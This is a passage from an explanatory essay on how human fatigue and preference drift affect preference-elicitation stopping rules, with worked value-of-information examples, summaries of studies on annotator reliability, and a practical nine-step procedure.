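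Only 404 of the study's 1,410 participants completed at least three sessions and passed every attention check, and 132 of those completed all five sessions. People who found the questions tedious probably left or failed a check, so the average participant may have been less consistent than these results suggest.

### Why crowds look steady and small teams decline

The results from the crowd workers and the Setswana students are compatible. The crowd had thousands of members, and those who did poorly or got bored could leave without affecting the later figures. The Setswana project had only three annotators and needed all of them for every tweet. If one of the three loses interest, agreement falls in two of the three pairs used to calculate κ, whereas one careless person among 657 barely changes an average.

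Crowd workers can also stop whenever they like. Hata and colleagues suggest that their workers took breaks or left when they felt tired, in which case the record would not include answers given while tired. The students evidently put off some batches, but they still had to finish them.

People with fixed shifts have even less choice, and their work seems to suffer. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a 2021 analysis of 117,402 radiology reports drafted by junior doctors. Senior colleagues made more changes to the drafts as the workday went on. The drafts partly recovered around midday, but less so towards the end of the week. The number of changes is an imperfect measure of error, since the senior doctors' habits and the mix of patients may also vary with the time of day. The paper also cites a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms at a workshop. They correctly cleared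 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but 72% in the late morning.

The type of task also matters. A worker who checks whether captions fit images can settle into a routine that stays accurate and gets faster. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou, 2018) cites three studies in which labels became more reliable towards the end of a session. Its own analysis ignored labels beyond a certain point to avoid the effects of fatigue, so it could not have detected those effects. Deciding whether a tweet is negative or merely reports bad news requires a fresh judgement each time, and a routine is more likely to blur the distinction. Comparing two chatbot replies is more like judging tweets, but involves much more reading.

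## Stopping rules for people who tire

Fatigue and drift can make a stopping rule unreliable in three ways. Each answer may take more effort, each answer may provide less information, or the respondent's preferences may change during the session.

### When each answer costs more

A rising query cost is the easiest change to handle because value-of-information rules already compare a question's benefit with its cost. The designer only has to make the cost depend on how much the respondent has already done.

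*QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) simulates a system that searches for the best design when several goals conflict and the weight a person gives each goal is unknown. The system has a fixed budget for three kinds of action. Testing a design uses 5 units. Asking which of two designs the person prefers uses 1. Asking for an *adjustment*, meaning how much one feature would have to change to make two designs equally good, uses 1.15. The 1.15 figure comes from an experiment in which 83 roofing professionals needed about 15% more time and effort for adjustments than for comparisons. At each step the system takes the action with the highest expected benefit per unit of budget.

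In one trial, Burnat made adjustments more expensive with use:

cost of the next adjustment = 1.15 × (1 + α × adjustments so far)

The fatigue coefficient, α, sets how fast the price climbs. At α = 0.15, an adjustment costs four times its starting price after 20 of them. Comparisons stayed at 1 unit throughout. These are averages over five simulated runs:

| α | Adjustments | Comparisons | All queries | Regret |
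|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 60 | 159 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 53 | 39 | 92 | 0.03 ± 0.06 |
| 0.10 | 47 | 42 | 89 | 0.13 ± 0.21 |
| 0.15 | 38 | 32 | 70 | 0.14 ± 0.18 |

The system asked far fewer questions as the query cost rose. Its recommendations seem to have got worse, but regret varied too much across the five runs to be sure.

The price formula suggests that the system had slightly less of its budget left for testing designs at α = 0.15 than at α = 0, although Burnat says that it moved its budget towards testing. If the budget was 500 units, as in the main experiments, the system used about 114 units on adjustments at α = 0 and about 165 at α = 0.15, where it got fewer than half as many answers. The 38th adjustment would have used about 7.5 units, more than testing a design.

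The simulated person's answers never became less reliable. Burnat notes that tired people may also answer more erratically, and leaves modeling both effects to future work. With real people, the late adjustments would probably have been both tiring and uninformative.

A rising cost at least guarantees that a rule based on EVOI will stop. In the example of plans A and B, perfect knowledge is worth at most 5 units, when the odds are even. If the first query costs 0.1 units and each later one costs 0.1 more than the one before, the 50th costs 5, so the system will never ask it, however far ahead it plans. A confidence threshold doesn't guarantee stopping, because it ignores the cost.

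### When each answer tells the system less

At the start of the A-or-B example, a query's EVOI is 10r − 6, so a fall in reliability r from 0.8 to 0.7 halves the EVOI from 2 to 1. With a query cost of 0.5, the one-step rule stops once r is below 0.65.

That limit changes as answers come in. If p is the probability that the currently recommended plan is the better one, the same calculation gives:

EVOI = 10 × (r − p), or 0 if r is below p

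A single answer can therefore improve this decision only if the respondent's reliability exceeds the system's confidence in its current recommendation. This makes a small loss of reliability matter more once the system has learned something. Suppose the first answer is "B" and the system now recommends B with a confidence of 0.727. The next query is worth 0.73 at r = 0.8, but only 0.23 if the respondent's reliability has slipped to 0.75.

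Information gain falls even faster. When the odds are even, an answer provides 0.278 bits at a reliability of 0.8, 0.119 at 0.7 and 0.029 at 0.6. A respondent at 0.6 would have to answer nearly ten questions to provide as much information as one answer at 0.8.

Fatigue also weakens the case for planning ahead. At a reliability of 0.6, two answers together were worth 0.48. If reliability falls to 0.55 for the second answer, the pair is worth 0.24. At 0.1 per query, the net gain from the two-question plan then drops from 0.332 to 0.092.

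The system should also weight each answer according to the person's reliability when they gave it. An "A" at a reliability of 0.8 multiplies the odds on A by 4, while a "B" at 0.6 divides them by only 1.5, so the two no longer cancel out. If the probability that A is better starts at 0.6, it is 0.8 after both answers.

### Confidence that tired answers don't deserve

A confidence threshold is most dangerous when the system doesn't notice the fatigue. Even if the respondent is tossing a coin, the 95% rule stops after six answers on average, and a system that assumes a reliability of 0.8 reports at least 96% confidence. The correct figures depend on the true reliability:

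| True reliability | Chance that A is better when "A" leads by two | Chance that B is better when "B" leads by three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, as assumed | 96% | 98% |
| 0.7 | 89% | 89% |
| 0.6 | 77% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% |

In the last case the answers contain no information, so A is still the better bet when the system recommends B with 98% confidence.

Giving the system the true reliability removes the false confidence, but it also means asking more questions of someone who is already tired. At r = 0.6, the 95% rule takes 36 queries on average. If reliability keeps falling, the probability may never reach the threshold. As an extreme case, suppose reliability starts at 0.8 and its distance from one half is halved after every answer. Even if every answer were "B", the probability that B is better would never rise above about 90%.

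A safer approach is to have the system estimate the respondent's reliability as well as their preferences. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities that the respondent is alert, with a reliability of 0.8, or answering at random. Two "A" answers are then about three times as likely if A is better as they are if B is better. The probability that A is better rises to 82% rather than 96%, so the system asks again. A longer run of "A" answers would raise both the probability that A is better and the probability that the respondent is alert. This works only if random answers look random. Someone who always clicks on the left will seem alert unless the system keeps changing which option is on the left.

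### When the preference itself moves

If a person's preferences change during the session, an answer that was accurate when they gave it may no longer be. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* that a person may change their aim while a system is optimising for them, whereas the usual methods assume that all the answers reflect one fixed preference.

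One way to allow for change is to let confidence decay between questions. Suppose there is a 5% chance before each new answer that the respondent has switched from preferring one plan to preferring the other. After one "A", the probability that A is better is 0.857. It falls to 0.821 by the next question, and a second "A" raises it only to 0.948, so the 95% rule now needs a third answer. If the chance of a switch were 20%, no run of answers could raise the probability above about 0.925, and the rule would never end the questioning.

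Under this model, confidence also keeps decaying after the last question, so a long interview well before the decision may be less useful than a short one just before it.

It is harder to decide which preference the system should serve when a respondent's answers change. The later answers deserve more weight if the respondent was learning what they want, but the earlier ones do if the respondent got tired and began to judge everything on one easy feature. Both can produce the same sequence of choices. The obvious remedy is to show the respondent two of their conflicting answers, preferably when they are rested, and ask which one they still agree with.

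### Ending a session and ending the elicitation

A question that is no longer worth asking a tired person may be worth asking the same person tomorrow, so the system needs two tests. It should end the session when no question is worth its cost at the respondent's current reliability. It should end the elicitation only when no question would be worth its cost even after a rest, including the cost of the break.

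Suppose the odds in the A-or-B example are still 1.5 to 1, each query costs 0.5, and reliability has fallen to 0.62. A query is now worth 0.2, less than its cost, so the one-step rule ends the session. If a night's rest would restore reliability to 0.8, a query would be worth 2, or 1.5 after subtracting its cost. Resuming the next day is then worthwhile if the delay and inconvenience cost less than 1.5. If there is only a 60% chance that the respondent will return, the expected benefit drops to 0.9.

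A rest may not restore reliability, however. The short breaks on Mechanical Turk got more work out of people without making it more accurate. The system also has to ask the person something to find out whether a break has helped. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* describes this problem for systems that pass some cases to a human expert and handle the others themselves. A system that rarely consults the expert can't detect when the expert has recovered, so the paper suggests consulting them occasionally just to check.

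Another option is to replace the respondent. This usually works well for factual labels, but a new person may have different preferences. Suppose a stranger shares the original respondent's preference on 80% of questions and reports their own with a reliability of 0.8. Their answer matches the original respondent's preference with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so the stranger is a better guide only once the original respondent's reliability has dropped below 0.68. Repeating the question to the same stranger stops helping beyond a certain point, because it only gives better evidence of what the stranger wants.

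If the goal is to learn what a whole population prefers, adding new respondents is useful in itself. But replacing people as they tire means gathering fewer answers from those who tire quickly, and their preferences may differ from everyone else's.

### Tracking reliability, and what it costs

All this assumes that the system can tell how reliable the respondent is. Without correct answers to check against, that is difficult.

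Hidden repeats are the most direct way to detect fatigue. If errors are independent, two answers to the same question agree 68% of the time at a reliability of 0.8 and 58% at 0.7. Detecting that difference at 5% significance with 80% power takes about 360 repeats in each phase of the session. At 10 seconds each, that is an hour of repeats per phase, which would itself cause fatigue. Even a drop from 0.8 to random answers, which agree 50% of the time, takes about 115 repeats per phase to detect.

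*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded repeats, which made up 75 of its 1,047 judgements (about 7%), from both training and evaluation. Seventy-five repeats are enough to roughly estimate average reliability but far too few to track how it changes. A system that updates after every answer can use repeats, because a second answer whose error is independent of the first's is further evidence about the preference.

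The timing of repeats affects how well designers can tell fatigue from a change of preference. When the system repeats an early question late in the session, agreement is 62% if the respondent's reliability has fallen from 0.8 to 0.7, and 61% if reliability has held at 0.8 but the respondent has changed their mind on a fifth of the pairs. When the system instead repeats a late question a few minutes later, agreement is 58% for the tired respondent and 68% for the one who changed their mind. Designers who want to separate the two therefore need some repeats close together, with enough other questions in between that people don't remember their answer.

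Questions with obvious answers are easier to score than repeats, but they can be too easy to detect fatigue. Suppose fatigue halves β in the logistic model. Reliability then falls from 80% to 67% on a typical pair, but only from 99% to 91% on a question with an obvious answer. A tired respondent would pass all ten such checks about 38% of the time. Unlike repeats, these checks also provide no information about the respondent's preferences.

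Other signs of fatigue can be measured without asking extra questions. In the Setswana project, Abdulmumin and colleagues counted runs of at least five identical labels, which they treated as a tentative sign of labelling without thought. These runs became more common from the fifth batch onwards, where agreement fell most, and mainly for two of the three students. But a change in the mix of tweets can also lengthen runs.

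Comparisons offer a cleaner version of this test. If the system randomises which option appears on the left, a careful respondent should choose left about half the time, whatever they prefer. Ten choices in a row on the same side would occur by chance in about 9% of 100-question sessions, so a run of that length is a reason to look more closely. This test catches people who keep clicking on one side, but not those who click at random.

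Response times can rule out answers given too quickly for the person to have thought about them. Ou and colleagues asked people to judge machine-written summaries or adjusted photographs. After the study, they decided whose data to keep using quality checks that included a minimum time per round of 3 seconds for text and 1 second for images. A minimum doesn't detect someone who takes ten seconds but pays no attention, and raising it would penalise people who have become faster through practice.

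Runs and response times require no extra questions but are unreliable signals, so it makes sense to combine them with repeats and checks, which are more reliable but add questions. The system can monitor runs and response times throughout and insert a cluster of repeats or checks only when those look suspicious. This reduces the number of extra questions but doesn't make a small sample of repeats any more precise. For most short sessions, a designer will do better to assume a plausible decline in reliability than to try to measure it.

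### Tired, or finding the questions harder?

As a system learns, it tends to ask people to choose between more closely matched options. Burnat's system, for example, picks the pair that splits its remaining hypotheses about the person most evenly. Once it has settled the large differences, the person will often find these pairs hard to separate. Bıyık and colleagues found that simulated users, who never tired, gave particularly few wrong answers early on when questions were chosen by information gain.

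Under the logistic model, it is hard to tell a close question from a tired respondent because reliability depends on β multiplied by the utility gap between the options. If reliability is 0.8 at a gap of 10 units, halving either the gap or β reduces it to 0.67, and we can't tell which has happened from the answers to that one question.

If errors are independent, the repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* imply a reliability of about 0.85 when people had first called one reply much better, and 0.71 when they had first called it slightly better. A session that moved from clear choices to close ones would therefore appear to show considerable fatigue even if the respondent stayed alert.

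*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people answer unreliably when two options are almost identical and also when they have too little in common to compare easily. In its model, each option has a distance from the person's ideal, and the noise grows with the square of that distance. In the logistic version with a noise setting of 1, reliability is 0.65 when the squared distances are 1 and 3, but 0.50 when they are 101 and 103, although the difference is the same. A system that moves from poor options towards good ones could therefore get more reliable answers as it goes, which might hide real fatigue.

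Mistaking fatigue for a close question usually does more harm than the reverse. Suppose the true gap is 10 units and fatigue has halved β. A system that still assumes the old β will infer a gap of about 5. It may then stop because the options seem nearly equal, even though the respondent could lose 10 units. If the system instead mistakes a close question for fatigue, it sends the respondent home to rest when there was little left to gain. This wastes time but rarely leads to a bad decision.

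Designers can separate fatigue from question difficulty by including a few fixed comparisons at random positions. If people become less consistent on those as well, harder questions can't be the reason. The options in each fixed comparison should differ clearly, but not so much that a tired respondent would still get it right. In a session of a dozen questions, one person's answers to these comparisons provide very little information. Data from hundreds of earlier respondents can show how reliability usually changes with position, and the system can use that average curve for the next person.

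### Predicting when someone will tire

Some recent systems learn such a curve, but they handle factual questions rather than preferences. They send each question to either a person or a classifier, whichever is more likely to be right.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) makes human performance depend on how many cases the person has handled so far. During training, the system gets a reward for each correct decision and a growing penalty if it sends the person more cases than an upper limit allows. It also has a lower limit, so it can't stop using the person. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* describes the assumed pattern as a warm-up followed by a decline. A rule based on this pattern won't treat poor performance during the warm-up as fatigue, but it will be wrong about anyone who follows a different pattern.

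*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* does not assume a particular shape for the accuracy curve. It tests two systems on image labelling. One learns a separate policy for each of 50 positions in a session. The other uses a neural network with a memory, which also receives the person's recent record of right and wrong answers. The people are simulated and follow the accuracy curves of three real crowd workers.

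In a simulation of the worker who was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply, the system that ignored time reached 90.4% accuracy, the position-based system 93.8%, and the system with a memory 93.7%. When the researchers replayed that worker's actual answers, the system with a memory gained 3.8 percentage points over the one that ignored time. The gain was 1.8 points for a worker with a temporary lapse, close to the roughly 2 points in simulation. For the third worker it was 0.8 points, too small to confirm with 200 answers.

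Almost all of the improvement came from training each system on the curve of the same worker it then faced, which showed when that worker would tire. Without any feedback on the worker's answers, the system with a memory still reached 93.3% for the first worker. Someone designing a preference interview has no such curve for a new respondent. Feedback mattered more when the simulated worker departed from the expected pattern, but it requires correct answers, which preference questions don't have.

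The master's thesis *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) considers a team instead of one person. It simulates three groups of 30 annotators and selects one annotator for each item. Annotators lose 2% of accuracy after 50 labels and another 2% after every 20 more, counted over the current and previous work periods of the day. A second set of runs uses 4%. Mood also affects accuracy. Each run covers up to 1,224 labels over two simulated days.

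Mortágua compared a selector that used only past accuracy with one that also used mood and fatigue. The fuller version produced 36.8% more correct labels with the 2% penalty and 42.3% more with the 4% penalty. Adding fatigue to a version that already used past accuracy and mood produced 15.9% and 24.4% more correct labels, respectively. The classifier trained on the fuller version's labels improved much less, by 2.5% and 3.7% over the classifier trained on labels from the version that used past accuracy alone.

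These gains depend heavily on the simulation's design. Mortágua found no measurements of how fast annotators tire and chose the penalties by judgement. The selector used the same factors that generated the errors. The fatigue is also severe if one person does most of the work. If the penalties are additive, someone who labelled everything in two consecutive periods would handle 408 items and lose 36 or 72 percentage points of accuracy.

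If the 30 annotators shared the work equally, each would label about 14 items in two periods, and nobody would reach the 50 items at which fatigue begins. The thesis didn't test equal sharing, which might have achieved part of the gain without measuring anyone's mood or fatigue. For preference data, any method of choosing annotators has another drawback, because it also determines whose preferences count.

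### A practical rule

The following procedure combines these ideas for a system that must recommend something to one person. Researchers have tried some steps on people, but none of the studies described so far tested the whole procedure.

1. Before the session, decide how much utility a minute of the respondent's time is worth, and set a maximum number of questions. Experiments on people have compared sessions of different lengths, but they didn't derive a maximum from the cost of answering.

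2. Start with a practice question whose answer doesn't count. Bansback and colleagues did this with everyone in their health survey, so they had no group without practice for comparison.

3. Randomise which option appears on which side, and place a few fixed comparisons at random positions. If the session is long enough, repeat some questions a few minutes apart. Researchers have used randomised positions and repeats with people to measure consistency, but not to decide when to stop.

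4. After each answer, update the system's beliefs about both the preference and the respondent's reliability. Let reliability rise a little at first and fall later, using data from earlier respondents if there are any. The evidence for modelling reliability over time comes from simulations and replayed labels, not from live preference sessions.

5. Compare the value of the best question, or of a short series of questions, with the current cost of asking. End the session if nothing is worth its cost. So far, researchers have tested this kind of stopping rule only on simulated respondents.

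6. If the respondent starts answering implausibly fast, or always on the same side, end the session early and give the recent answers less weight. Researchers have used such signs to exclude people afterwards. Their use as a live signal to stop is untested here.

7. If more questions would be worth asking after a rest, offer another session. Begin it by repeating a few important questions, and ask the respondent to resolve any contradictions. The evidence from people is mixed for breaks, and there is none here for resolving contradictions in this way.

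8. End the elicitation when no question would justify another session. This step has been worked out only in theory, and the answer depends on how much a rest really helps.

9. Let the respondent leave at any time, and give them the best recommendation so far. Ou and colleagues tested a version of this with 360 people, who could finish from the fifth round onwards if they were satisfied and had to stop after 20 rounds. Average satisfaction was above the midpoint of the scale with all six interfaces. The study didn't compare people's own stopping points with an automatic rule, so it can't show whether they stopped too early or too late.
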